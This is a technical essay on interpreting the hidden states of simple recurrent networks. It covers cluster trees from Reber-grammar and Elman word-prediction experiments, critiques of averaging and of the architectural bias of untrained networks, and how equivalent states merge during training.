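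The three-unit networks that confused the two Xs did not produce this tree, because their states for nodes 1 and 3 nearly coincided. Cutting the invented tree at 0.6 also groups these nodes together, but a lower cut separates them, and that network's predictions are correct throughout. In the three-unit networks, the states after BT and BTX are almost equal, so reading another X takes both to almost the same state, and the predictions after that X are wrong in at least one case.

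### Fifteen hidden units: the same behaviour without the clean clusters

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues repeated the analysis on a network with fifteen hidden units, also trained on 200,000 strings from the unrestricted grammar. The network recognised the grammar perfectly, but only nodes 4 and 5 seemed to have a single typical state. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 each had several clusters, divided according to the arrow that led into the node. For instance, the state after reaching node 2 by P was in a different cluster from the state after reaching it by X, even though the possible continuations are the same.

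Node 4, one of the two exceptions, had nothing to divide because only one arrow leads into it, the V from node 2. Node 5, the other exception, is the only node where the network grouped together the hidden states from two different arrows. It is also the only node where the next symbol is certain. The string ends there, so the hidden state is never needed as context for another letter. That may be why the network grouped them, although the experiment did not test this.

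If each of the seven arrows into nodes 1, 2 and 3 has its own cluster, and nodes 4 and 5 and the start have one each, the tree contains ten clusters, while the grammar has six nodes. Someone who did not know the grammar would count ten states. That count could correctly describe the network, because a machine with several interchangeable states can accept exactly the same strings as a smaller one, but it would not describe the smallest machine that can do the job. Moving the cut may not help. If two clusters for node 1 lie on distant branches, any cut high enough to unite them will also include states from other nodes. Merging interchangeable states requires information about what follows them, which becomes available only when someone builds the transitions of a finite-state machine.

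Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call the close match between states and nodes in the three-unit network "rather the exception than the rule". They explain that three units leave so little room that training pushes the network towards states that depend only on the current node. A larger network has room for several versions of the same node, and training does not push it to merge them because every version gives the right predictions. Cleeremans and colleagues also conclude that the states correspond to the nodes only under severe constraints, and that the network otherwise tends to represent the arrows between nodes separately.

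This explanation fits the results, including the runs in which three units were too few to keep nodes 1 and 3 apart. But the evidence covers only two network sizes, with a single published tree for the larger one and no count of how many three-unit runs matched the grammar. Training several networks at each size from four hidden units up would show where the clean clusters disappear and how much the results depend on the random starting weights. The fifteen-unit result already means that a messy tree is no evidence that a network has failed to learn the grammar.

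### The length limit: grouping by prediction, letter and path

The correct prediction at a node often depends on the path into it when strings are limited to eight letters, though it never does in the unrestricted grammar. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered the hidden states of the fifteen-unit network trained on the 21 short strings to see how this changed them. They found that the states were grouped by similar predictions, the same current letter, and similar paths, all at once.

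The hidden states most often clustered by the letters they predict. States produced by T2, X2 and P1, the three arrows into node 2, clustered together because they all predict T or V. T1 leads to node 1 and X1 to node 3, but their states clustered together because both predict X or S.

States produced by the letter V did not follow this pattern. They all fell into one large cluster, whether the V led to node 4 or to the end of the string, and this cluster split into V1 and V2 only at a lower level. States that predict V or P therefore shared a branch with states that predict the end marker. The states produced by a final S also predict the end marker, but they were elsewhere in the tree, so node 5 no longer had its own cluster in this network.

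At the lowest level, the clusters divided by path. V1 split into early and late occurrences, such as the V of PV and the V of TSSXXV. This split can matter for the prediction, because a late V leaves less room for further letters. But V2 also split by path, even though it always predicts the end marker with full certainty, so a split by path doesn't show that the path affects the network's output.

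Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attribute the mixture to two influences on the hidden state. Training pushes states with the same prediction towards each other, since the same output weights have to produce that prediction from all of them. Each incoming letter also affects the state differently, even where the prediction doesn't require a difference.

The 1989 report prints four of this network's hidden states in full, so it is possible to check how the principles trade off in actual distances:

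| Two histories | Nodes | Predictions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSSXXV and TSSSXXV | 4 and 4 | P or V; V | 0.53 |
| TXX and TSSSXXV | 2 and 4 | T or V; V | 1.28 |
| TXX and TXXVPX | 2 and 2 | T or V; V | 1.41 |
| TXXVPX and TSSSXXV | 2 and 4 | V; V | 1.57 |

The two closest states share a letter, a node and most of their paths, but the network's predictions from them differ. The two states with identical predictions are the furthest apart. The state after TXX is closer to a state for node 4 than to the other state for node 2, so no clustering method that starts from these distances would join the two node 2 states first. Four states can't represent the whole tree, in which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues saw prediction as the main influence outside the V cluster, but they do show that the distance between two states doesn't reliably indicate how similar the network's predictions are.

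## Averaging over contexts to find word classes

The Carnegie Mellon group clustered individual hidden states, but each of the 29 leaves in Elman's best-known tree is the average of all the states recorded after a particular word. Averaging makes the tree show similarities between words instead of histories, and keeps it small enough to print. But it can also produce convincing word classes from a network that has learned nothing.

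### A network trained on short sentences

Elman wrote a program that generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate" and "cat move". For each sentence, it picked a random template (for example, human noun, verb of eating, food noun) and filled each slot with a random word of the right kind. He then joined the sentences into one stream without marking the boundaries between them. The paper gives the stream's length as both 27,534 and 27,354 words, but the difference is too small to matter here.

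Each word's input code was a list of 31 numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in a position that no other word used (two positions were spare). The codes were therefore all equally far apart, with "dog" no closer to "cat" than to "smash". The network could learn which words were similar only from the order in which words occurred. It had 150 hidden units and went through the stream six times, learning to predict the next word.

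Measured against the word that actually came next, the final error was 0.88, not much better than the 1.0 that a network gets by leaving every output off. As with the Reber strings, much of that error is unavoidable. Elman therefore worked out how often each word came next across all the sentences that had begun the same way, and compared the outputs with those frequencies. The root mean squared error was then 0.053. Since the outputs need not add up to 1, as probabilities do, he also calculated the cosine of the angle between the outputs y and the frequencies p:

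```
cos(y, p) = (y · p) / (|y| |p|)
```

A cosine of 1 means that the outputs are in exactly the right proportions, whatever their overall size. The mean was 0.916, so the network had learned the frequencies fairly well. Elman gives no score for a simpler predictor, such as one that uses only the current word, so it is unclear how much context the network needed to do this.

### The tree of 29 words

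Elman recorded the states with the weights frozen and clustered the 29 averages. The main division in the tree was between verbs and nouns. The verbs divided by whether they take a direct object always, sometimes or never. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and then into smaller groups that match the templates closely:

| Group in the tree | Words | Where the templates allow them |
|---|---|---|
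| Humans | boy, girl, man, woman | Before every kind of verb; after some |
| Small animals | cat, dog, mouse | Before and after some verbs |
| Large animals | dragon, lion, monster | Only at the start of a sentence |
| Food | bread, cookie, sandwich | Only after "eat" |
| Breakable things | glass, plate | Only after verbs like "smash" |
| Other things | book, car, rock | Before verbs like "move"; after some verbs |

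Elman describes this hierarchy as "soft" and implicit. The network has no built-in levels. A class is a region of the space of hidden states, and a broader class is a larger region. Some regions lie far apart, while others have blurred edges and marginal members. The network also has no information about what the words refer to, so labels like "food" come from the reader. James McClelland compared the network's task to learning a language by listening to the radio.

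Elman then tested how far a word's place in the tree depends on its context. He invented the word "zog", gave it a code the network had never received, and replaced "man" with it throughout 10,000 new sentences. With the weights still frozen, he recorded and clustered the averages again. "Zog" took the place that "man" had occupied, near "woman", "girl" and "boy".

Elman suggests that people might guess the meaning of a new word from word order in much the same way. In the network, though, the code for "zog" presumably used a spare position that had been 0 throughout training. Backpropagation does not change a weight whose input is always 0, so the weights from that position would still have had their random starting values. Any resemblance between the averages for "zog" and "man" must then have come from the words before "zog".

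### Plate's objection

In a footnote, Elman credits Tony Plate with pointing out that this averaging is dangerous. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class tend to follow the same kinds of words. The average states for words of the same class will therefore be similar even if the network has learned nothing.

For example, suppose nouns and verbs alternate, with every pairing equally common, and an untrained network has two hidden units. The first unit takes an arbitrary value for each current word, and the second takes an arbitrary value for each preceding word.

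| Word | First unit | Second unit | Average state |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | 0.40 | 0.60 after "see", 0.00 after "chase" | 0.40, 0.30 |
| girl | 0.50 | 0.60 after "see", 0.00 after "chase" | 0.50, 0.30 |
| see | 0.55 | 0.90 after "boy", 0.50 after "girl" | 0.55, 0.70 |
| chase | 0.45 | 0.90 after "boy", 0.50 after "girl" | 0.45, 0.70 |

The averages for the two nouns are 0.10 apart, as are those for the two verbs, and each noun average is at least 0.40 from each verb average, so a tree of the averages would separate nouns from verbs. But among the individual states, "boy" after "see" is 0.10 from "girl" after "see" and 0.60 from "boy" after "chase". If you cluster all eight states by average linkage and cut at 0.2, the largest of the three clusters contains two nouns and two verbs. Averaging removes the effect of which verb came before, but keeps the difference between following a verb and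 following a noun.

The same effect could produce the finer classes in Elman's tree. In his templates, food nouns follow only "eat", and large animals never follow a verb in their own sentence.

Plate's remedy is to cluster the individual occurrences and check that each one is closer to other occurrences of the same word than to those of any other word. The example above fails this check, but Elman's network passed it. He clustered all the recorded states, which produced a tree too large to print, and reports that no occurrence of any word appeared on another word's branch. The upper part of the tree was the same as before.

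The individual states also showed differences between contexts that averaging had removed. Within the branches for "boy" and "girl", occurrences at the start of a sentence mostly clustered together, as did those at the end. Sentence-final occurrences grouped by the words before them, whereas sentence-initial ones had only the end of an unrelated sentence before them.

However, passing Plate's check does not prove that training produced the classes. Suppose the example is changed so that each word has its own unit, set to 1 for that word and 0 otherwise, and the unit for the preceding word is kept. Occurrences of the same word are then at most 0.60 apart, and occurrences of different words are at least 1.41 apart, so every state passes. Average linkage still joins the verbs first (at 1.44), then the nouns (at 1.48), and finally the two classes (at 1.51). The margins are thin, but the network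 is untrained. Sakurai and Hyodo (2002), in *Simple recurrent networks and random indexing*, report that Elman's word tree can be obtained without training the network.

Elman averaged his network's hidden states largely because they were hard to cluster and even harder to draw. Faster computers have since removed the difficulty of clustering. A 2026 forum post, *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering*, clusters internal activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a modern language model that is not a recurrent network. The post records activations for almost 25 million word fragments and builds the clusters from a sample of a million. The word "in" appears in several clusters, including separate ones for "in" after a verb, in medical texts and at the start of a sentence. Averaging all the activations for "in" would have hidden these distinctions.

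### What the word order already contains

Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's experiment, but their network had an error of 0.2, compared with 0.05 for his. Its averaged hidden states also separated nouns from verbs poorly. They suggest that their input code, which gave each word one unit, may have reduced the accuracy. But the code in Elman's published account also gave each word one position, so the cause was probably something else.

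They then tried to build the tree without a network. For each word, they calculated from the text the probability of every possible next word, and clustered the words by those probabilities. The result was very similar to the tree from their network's averages. They also tried two other ways of grouping the hidden states, and found a corresponding statistic for each:

| What they averaged | Corresponding statistic of the text | Tree from the network |
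|---|---|---|
| States after a given word | Probabilities of the next word | Nouns and verbs poorly separated |
| States before a given word, when the network has to predict it | Probabilities of the preceding word | Much better |
| Change in the state when a given word arrives | Change in the next-word probabilities | About as good as the second |

Chater and Conkey conclude that the hidden states reflect the statistics of the sequences quite directly, and that none of these trees is the correct one.

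Elman's templates help explain why next-word probabilities are poor at separating nouns from verbs. "Bread" and "sleep" can each occur only at the end of a sentence, so the next word is always the first word of a random new sentence. The two therefore have the same next-word probabilities, and predicting the next word doesn't require a network to distinguish them. Elman's tree still put them on opposite sides of its main division, probably because "bread" follows "eat" while "sleep" follows a human noun, which is the kind of influence Plate described.

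Comparing "sleep" and "smell" would be a better test of learning. In the templates both follow only human nouns, but "smell" takes an object and "sleep" does not. An untrained network can separate them only by their arbitrary codes, whereas a trained one must separate them to predict well. One pair could move apart by chance, so the comparison would need several networks and preferably several such pairs.

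Similar classes appear in the statistics of ordinary English. *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) describes work by Steven Finch and Nick Chater on text from online discussion groups. They counted which words occurred within two places on either side of each common word, then clustered the common words by those counts. The clusters corresponded closely to grammatical and semantic classes, and some were better than Elman's. Thornton concludes that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly describe the training data, not the network.

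That seems right about the tree of averages, since a short program that counts word pairs would produce much the same tree. But the network had no table of word pairs. It received one word at a time and had to learn from its errors which differences mattered for the next prediction and how to use them. We have evidence that it learned both, because its outputs matched the true frequencies. Elman measured this match before he drew any tree.

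The network also learned some things that a word's overall statistics don't capture. The word after "boy" is a verb when "boy" starts a sentence, but it is the first noun of the next sentence when "boy" ends one. A table with one row for "boy" mixes these two cases, and so does the average of the hidden states for "boy". Checking whether the network separates them requires looking at the individual states.

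### Following the states through a sentence

Even a tree of individual states leaves out the order in which they occurred. Elman (1991) objects in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* that trees show the space of states only indirectly and give little emphasis to the movement from each state to the next. He wanted to see that movement in a network with 70 hidden units that read longer sentences, such as "dog who boys feed sees girl", where "sees" has to agree with "dog" rather than the nearer noun "boys".

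The network failed to learn when it received the full range of sentences from the start, so he trained it in four stages. The first contained only simple sentences, and by the last, three quarters of the sentences had relative clauses. On new sentences, the mean cosine between its outputs and the true frequencies was 0.852.

Nobody can plot a path through 70 dimensions, so Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most:

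```
m      = mean of all recorded states h(t)
C      = mean of (h(t) − m)(h(t) − m)ᵀ
C v_k  = λ_k v_k,   with λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ λ_3 ...
z_k(t) = v_k · (h(t) − m)
```

The covariance matrix C measures how each pair of hidden units varies together. Each v_k is a direction in the space, λ_k is the variance of the states along it, and z_k(t) is the position of one state along it. Plotting z_k after each word of a sentence shows the path of the hidden state.

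The second component distinguished singular from plural subjects. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy", which have the same relative clause. The paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the clause, and came together once the network had read the main verb, when the subject's number no longer mattered. For the simple sentences "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", the paths differed only at the first word.

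A tree would probably not show a small difference carried forward from the first noun. The distances in a tree add up the differences in every direction, and each new word changes the state in many directions at once. If the states grouped mainly by current word, the "who" states from the two sentences would sit side by side in one part of the tree and the "chase" states in another, but the tree would not show that the small gap within each pair was the same.

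Other components corresponded to other parts of the grammar. In the plane of components 1 and 3, subject nouns lay above object nouns, and verbs occupied different positions according to whether they require, allow or exclude an object. Elman used components 1 and 11 for relative clauses. The path through a relative clause had roughly the same shape as the path through the main clause, but it was displaced and lay closer to the noun that the clause described. Each further level of embedding displaced the path again, until the pattern degraded after about three levels. This degradation did the most harm in sentences where a clause comes between a noun and its verb, because the network needs the noun again after the clause.

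These plots depend on the researcher's choices, just as trees do. Seventy components can be paired in 2,415 ways, and Elman selected the pairs that showed a grammatical pattern. Component 11 was informative even though ten others had at least as much variance, so variance is not the same as importance. A pattern selected from so many pairs needs checking on sentences that were not used to select it. Elman did find the same displaced path in all sentences with the same grammatical form, but he does not report how an untrained network's paths would look on the same axes.

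## Repeating the analysis before, during and after training

In their 1988 paper, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered the hidden states of one network before training, after 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and after 700 epochs. They trained the network on 12 strings from a reduced version of the Reber grammar, in which P and T each label one arrow, and S, X and V each label two.

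Before training, the tree already had a cluster for each letter, and each cluster divided again according to the preceding letters. Trees from trained networks contain both kinds of grouping too, so a single tree drawn after training can't show which branches the training produced.

### Why random weights give orderly trees

The order comes from the recurrent step itself. Suppose a network is in one of two different hidden states and then reads the same letter from either. The letter adds the same numbers in both cases, so any remaining difference has to pass through the context weights and the logistic function, whose slope is never more than 1/4:

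```
distance after the letter ≤ C × distance before it
C = ‖W_ctx‖ / 4
```

Here ‖W_ctx‖ is the largest factor by which the context weights can stretch a vector. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues (1991) started training from random weights between −0.5 and 0.5. With three hidden units, such weights can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 1.5, so C is at most 0.375 and every shared letter removes more than half of the difference.

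Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková, in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, apply this step repeatedly. For any two histories U and V followed by the same letters S, in a network with N hidden units:

```
distance between h(US) and h(VS) ≤ C^|S| × √N
```

Here √N is the longest distance between any two points in the cube of possible states, and |S| is the number of shared letters. In the three-unit network, two states can be at most 0.65 apart after one shared letter, 0.24 after two and 0.09 after three. States with the same last letter therefore cluster together, those with the same last two letters cluster more tightly, and so on. If the input weights for different letters differ enough to keep these groups apart, a clustering program will produce a tree that groups states by last letter and then by the path leading to it.

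The bound is weaker in larger networks, because more context weights of the same size can stretch a vector further. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues fed one letter repeatedly to networks with random weights. Networks with three hidden units took an average of three steps to settle to two decimal places, and networks with fifteen took eight.

Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater named this tendency the architectural bias of recurrent networks in 1999. The groups nest inside one another at ever smaller distances. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2003) proves that these groups form fractal clusters in networks with small initial weights. Clusters that nest neatly in a tree are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a hierarchy.

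### What Kolen's objection covers

Kolen used the same mathematics to attack the Carnegie Mellon results. He gave a network with two hidden units random weights, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and never trained it. When he ran the Reber strings of up to eight letters through it, the states clustered by their last two letters. Those two letters determine the node, so he argued that the clusters come free with the architecture, and called them "a property independent of its training". (The labels on his tree suggest that he drew one of the P arrows backwards, which doesn't affect the argument.)

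This is right about the small clusters but not about the large ones. In Kolen's tree, the states for node 5 are in two places, because those produced by S lie with the other S states and those produced by V with the other V states. The states for node 2 are scattered over the branches for T, P and X. In the trained three-unit network, by contrast, one cluster held all the states for node 5, whichever letter produced them. Contraction brings together histories that end in the same letters, but it doesn't explain why XS and VV would end up side by side.

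Training pulls states with the same prediction together, and Kolen accepts that the prediction task constrains how the clusters are arranged. But a random network would produce the path subdivisions inside each cluster even without training.

The tree from the fifteen-unit network is harder to judge. Its clusters split nodes 1, 2 and 3 by incoming arrow, and each arrow carries one letter. Much of that structure could therefore have existed before training, when the weights were random. A tree from the same network before training would help settle this, but Servan-Schreiber and colleagues did not publish one.

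### How well an untrained network can predict

Tiňo and colleagues measured how much useful information the untrained states contain. They ran a training sequence through a network with sixteen hidden units, divided its states into clusters, and counted how often each symbol followed each cluster. To predict the next symbol in a new sequence, they let the network update its state, found the nearest cluster, and used that cluster's counts instead of the network's output weights.

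They tried this on two sequences, each using four symbols. One recorded the changes in a laser's chaotic activity. The other came from a recursive language in which the second half of each string mirrors the first, so a good predictor has to remember the whole first half. The scores below measure the average surprise at each symbol, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is uniform guessing. The last column is for a variable-length Markov model, which predicts from the last few symbols and uses more of them where that helps.

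| Sequence | Clusters, untrained network | Clusters, trained network | Best Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Recursive language | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.62 |

On the laser data, the untrained network was nearly as useful as the trained one. On the recursive language, training closed about four fifths of the gap between the untrained network's score and 0.477, the lower limit that Tiňo and colleagues calculate for any predictor. A good score after training therefore doesn't show how much the training helped unless we also know the untrained network's score.

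Their rule is always to compare a trained network with Markov models and with clusters from the same network before training. For cluster trees, that means saving the initial weights, running the same strings through the untrained network, and clustering its hidden states with the same distance measure and linkage. Repeating this from several random starts is worthwhile because a single untrained network could group the states of a node by luck. The size of the initial weights also matters. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues note that larger ones would have made the path easier to see in their untrained tree.

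### Letters, then arrows, then paths

After 100 epochs on the reduced grammar, the hidden states still clustered by letter, but letters with similar successors had moved together. The start marker joined P and S, which can all be followed by X or S, and T joined V, since V can follow both. The path had almost disappeared from the tree. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues print the outputs for the two arrows labelled S, of which the first can be followed only by S or X, and the second ends the string:

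| Letter read | S | X | V | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First S | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Second S | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

At this stage the network made the same imprecise prediction for both. The paper describes it as having learned all the successors of each letter. That slightly overstates the result, because V never follows S but scores almost as high as the end marker.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explain why the network ignores context at first. Early in training, the weights from the letters to the hidden units keep changing, so the pattern each letter leaves on the context units changes too. A correction to the context weights that suits the patterns of one epoch is wrong for those of the next, so the corrections cancel out. The link between a letter and its possible successors stays the same throughout, so the network learns that first.

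Once each letter produces a steady pattern, the context units carry a reliable code for the previous letter, and the network can begin to use it. By about epoch 700, the states for the two Ss had separated, and the second S clustered with the second V, which also ends the string. Contraction alone doesn't explain this kind of grouping across letters, which appeared only after the network had learned to tell the arrows apart.

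Later still, the network learned to change its prediction after the same arrow depending on one early S, as in the earlier comparison of TSSXXV with TSSSXXV. It used a small difference between its states after the second X in the two cases. The paper gives no tree or epoch number for this last phase.

The path was therefore visible before training, nearly invisible at epoch 100, and relevant to the predictions by the end. Someone who saw only the first and last trees might think the network had kept its initial path information throughout training.

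### Reading trees drawn to different scales

Automatic scaling makes these trees hard to compare by eye. The untrained tree extended only to a distance of 0.6, because small weights keep all the states close together. By epoch 700, the overall differences had more than doubled since epoch 100. A gap of 0.06 between two paths would take up a tenth of the width of a tree that ends at 0.6, but only a twentieth of one that ends at 1.2. The network would seem to be losing the path even though the distance had not changed.

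The nearly identical outputs for the two Ss at epoch 100 support the reading of the tree. For other states, comparing numbers is safer. One simple measure is the average distance between states with the same letter but different paths, divided by the average distance between states with different letters. Reporting both averages along with the ratio would show whether states with the same letter had moved together or states with different letters had moved apart.

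### How much context the predictions use

Cluster trees show how hidden states differ, but even an untrained network's states differ depending on the path that led to them. To find out how much of the path affected the network's predictions, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared its outputs with the predictions of ideal observers that remember only the last few letters.

An observer of order 0 knows only how common each letter is. At order 1 it knows the current letter, at order 2 the previous one as well, and so on. When every choice in the unrestricted grammar is fifty-fifty, half of all Ss are loops at node 1 and half end the string, so the best predictions after an S are:

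| What the observer remembers | After TS | After XS |
|---|---|---|
| S only (order 1) | S 0.25, X 0.25, end 0.50 | S 0.25, X 0.25, end 0.50 |
| Both letters (order 2) | S 0.50, X 0.50 | End 1.00 |

For the experiment itself, they trained a network with fifteen hidden units on all 43 strings of up to eight letters. Training lasted 1,000 epochs. They tested the network before it began and every 50 epochs afterwards, 21 times in all, with the weights frozen and the whole set of strings presented once. For each order k from 0 to 6, they then calculated an average conditional probability for each letter a at each node n:

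```
ACP_k(a, n) = Σ over paths p of length k:  w(p, n) × P(a | p)
```

P(a | p) is the probability that a comes right after path p, and the weight w(p, n) reflects how likely that path is to lead to node n. Leaving out letters that cannot occur at a node gives 11 values for each order, one for each of the ten lettered arrows and one for the end marker. At every test, they averaged the network's outputs in a similar way and ran seven regressions, one for each order, to see which set of probabilities accounted for most of the variation.

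Before training, order 0 fitted best, but only because the network's outputs and the letter frequencies were both almost uniform. Order 1 fitted best at epochs 50 and 100, which agrees with the blurred predictions for S in the reduced grammar. Orders 2, 3, 4 and 5 then fitted best in turn, order 5 for much longer than the others. The fit for order 6 improved steadily but became good only much later in training. Some predictions under the length limit need all six letters.

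Each regression used only 11 averages, and the sets of probabilities are correlated, so several orders fitted fairly well at once. The sequence in which they became the best fit is more informative than any single percentage. The regressions also help in interpreting the untrained network's tree, because at epoch 0 the hidden states reflected the path while the outputs made almost no use of even the current letter.

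The contraction bound may explain why longer contexts took longer to learn. Each further letter shrinks the trace of earlier ones, so the weights have to change more before an old letter can alter a prediction. This is an inference from the two results, and the experiment did not test it.

### States that merge

In the examples so far, training has mostly taught the network to distinguish more histories. Training can also remove distinctions when the task makes most of them useless. Loek van Rossem and Andrew Saxe tracked this removal in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* by extracting a finite-state machine at every epoch. Their task, streaming parity, is to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which takes only two states.

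The recurrent network had 100 hidden units and was trained on every sequence of up to ten digits, starting from very small weights. The units were ReLUs, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Two sequences counted as the same state of the machine if their hidden states were closer than a hundredth of the standard deviation of all the hidden states.

At first there were only a few states, because the small weights left almost all the hidden states in the same place. The machine then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every sequence, which amounts to memorising the training set. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge, until every transition led back to an existing state. The network then suddenly became accurate at all the lengths Van Rossem and Saxe tested, up to 10,000 digits.

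Their explanation starts with two nearby states that need the same output. If the output is already right for one of them, moving the other closer will usually improve its output too, because the outputs change smoothly across the space. Gradient descent may therefore reduce the error by pulling the states together. Van Rossem and Saxe model this with two freely movable states and a separate output function for each continuation in the training data. If D is the squared distance between the states, their solution is:

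```
D_final = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B)
A = D_start − K × (mean squared difference in outputs at the start) / D_start
B = K × (mean squared difference in target outputs)
```

K is the number of continuations multiplied by how fast the states move relative to the output functions. The states merge completely, with D_final = 0, when B is zero and A is negative. B is zero only if the targets agree after every continuation, which is the definition of equivalent histories, restricted to the training data. A rough estimate turns the condition on A into:

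```
constant < N × G^(n − m)
```

Here N is the number of continuations, n is the length of the shortest continuation, and m is the length of the shorter history. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network shrinks distances, so it measures the contraction that produces the architectural bias. Merging should need enough data, small enough initial weights and long enough histories.

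All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on all future outputs. This is weak support, because a network that has fitted its training data would almost have to produce this result, since two histories in the same place get the same output. The pairs are also not independent, as a single group of 456 merged states would supply that many. The other predictions provide better evidence. Mergers began only above a certain history length, and accuracy on sequences of 100 digits jumped from chance to perfect once there was enough data and the initial weights were small enough. Van Rossem and Saxe also found that the average distance between states never fell during training, so the states did not merge just because the whole space had shrunk.

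Many equivalent histories continued to lead to separate states, perhaps because those states never came close enough to interact. The final machine therefore had far more than two states, although a standard procedure for combining interchangeable states reduced it to two. The fifteen-unit Reber network had the same kind of redundancy.

The model does not apply directly to the Carnegie Mellon networks. Van Rossem and Saxe's training accounted for each state's effect on later outputs, whereas Elman's procedure corrects each state only for the next prediction. Nodes 1 and 3 have the same next letters, so under Elman's procedure the pull could draw their states together even though later letters distinguish them. This may be why some three-unit networks confused the two Xs.

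### Training after the score is perfect

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, had already found signs of merging in networks whose accuracy could no longer improve. They trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units to recognise the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small languages over the letters a and b. Each network learned from 100,000 strings of 100 letters. Its accuracy on strings of 200 letters reached 100% within one or two epochs, and training continued until about epoch 22.

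To count states, the researchers built a tree of histories and merged those that the network classified alike and whose hidden states pointed in nearly the same direction. For the first six languages, the count tended to fall during training, despite some sharp temporary rises. The sixth language contains the strings in which the numbers of a's and b's differ by a multiple of three. The network was equally accurate on it at epochs 2 and 20, but they needed far fewer strings to extract the correct machine at epoch 20.

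The count did not fall in the same way for the seventh language, which allows a run of b's, then a's, then b's, then a's (any of which may be empty). Only three of five extractions for this language produced exactly the right machine.

Merrill and Tsilivis offer several explanations, all of which they call speculative. One is that the weights keep growing, which pushes each unit towards one of its limits, −1 or 1. If every unit were at a limit, the network would have a finite number of possible states and so would be a finite-state machine. Growing weights could not have had this effect in the parity network, because ReLUs have no upper limit. But van Rossem and Saxe's account does not depend on the type of unit, and they saw similar merging with units that do have limits.

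A tree made when a network first gets a perfect score may therefore contain divisions that further training would remove, though further training does not always remove them. The fifteen-unit Reber network was trained for ten times as long as a network of that size needed to pass the acceptance test, and its published tree still split three of the nodes.

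## Why similar histories leave graded, overlapping states

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues call the two influences behind their cluster trees "top-down" and "bottom-up" pressures. The first makes hidden states more similar when they require the same prediction, and the second makes them differ according to the letters the network has read. How much of that difference remains depends largely on how much it increases prediction error.

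### Differences that cost little or nothing

For a letter with probability p, the average error of its output unit rearranges to:

```
E(a) = p(1 − p) + (a − p)²
```

Training can reduce only the part of the error caused by the gap between the network's prediction and the true probability. Suppose the unit for S outputs 0.50 after BT and 0.52 after BTS, when both should be 0.50. The discrepancy adds 0.0004 to an unavoidable squared error of 0.25. The slope of the error with respect to the unit's output is only 0.04, so training barely moves the two hidden states closer together, even though they still differ.

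Two hidden states h and k can differ and still give the same outputs, as long as W_out · (h − k) = 0. In the Reber task W_out has seven rows, so with fifteen hidden units there are at least eight independent directions in which the state can move without changing any output. With three hidden units there may be none, and then every difference changes some output at least slightly. This may partly explain why the three-unit network produced the cleaner cluster tree.

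A difference between two hidden states that doesn't change the current output can still affect later outputs, because the context weights carry it into the next state. If the difference never affects a prediction, it doesn't change the error, so training doesn't push the network to remove it.

Training sometimes removes such differences anyway. The parity networks in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* merged many equivalent histories. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points to another cause, the noise from computing each weight change on only part of the data. In the simplest case it analyses, with one hidden layer, this noise shrinks the directions that don't affect the output. Lambrechts et al. (2022), in *Recurrent Networks, Hidden States and Beliefs in Partially Observable Environments*, found that as recurrent networks learned to choose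 actions, information about irrelevant variables faded from their hidden states.

Training was noisy for the Carnegie Mellon networks too, since it adjusted their weights after every letter. Their hidden states still carried traces of the path that led to them, probably because recurrence passes those traces from each state to the next.

### How a mark fades

Suppose two histories leave hidden states that differ by 0.4 on one unit. The network then reads the same letters after both, and each letter halves the difference:

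| Shared letters read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |

The difference never reaches zero, but it becomes harder to use in a prediction. To move an output unit from 0.1 to 0.9, its total input has to rise by about 4.4. If this hidden unit alone has to supply that rise, a difference of 0.4 needs a weight of 11. The required weight doubles with each further letter, reaching about 350 when the difference is 0.0125.

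The alternative is to make the mark fade more slowly. If nine tenths of the difference remained after each letter, 0.24 would be left after five letters and a weight of about 19 would be enough. But a unit with a longer memory separates recent letters less cleanly. Ignoring the squashing function, suppose a unit keeps half its value at each step and gains 0.4 whenever it reads a 1. Its value is 0.40 after 000001 and 0.39 after 111110, although the two histories differ at every position, because the faded marks of five old 1s add up to nearly as much as one fresh 1. If the unit kept only a quarter of its value, the results would be 0.40 and 0.13. The network therefore needs other units to resolve the overlap that slower fading creates.

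Untrained networks settle in about three steps with three hidden units and about eight with fifteen, which reflects the same fading. The difference in the table would drop below 0.01 on the sixth step, between those two settling times.

### Two sequences with the same middle

To test how hard it is to remember a letter while other letters intervene, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network with fifteen hidden units on two sequences, PSSSP and TSSST. The last letter repeats the first, and the Ss between them are the same in both sequences, so they don't help predict it.

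The outputs after the third S must differ between the two sequences, so the hidden states there must differ too. The current letter is S in both sequences, so the difference must come from the context units, and the states after the second S must already have differed. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step back to the first letter, so the network needs two versions of every state along the way.

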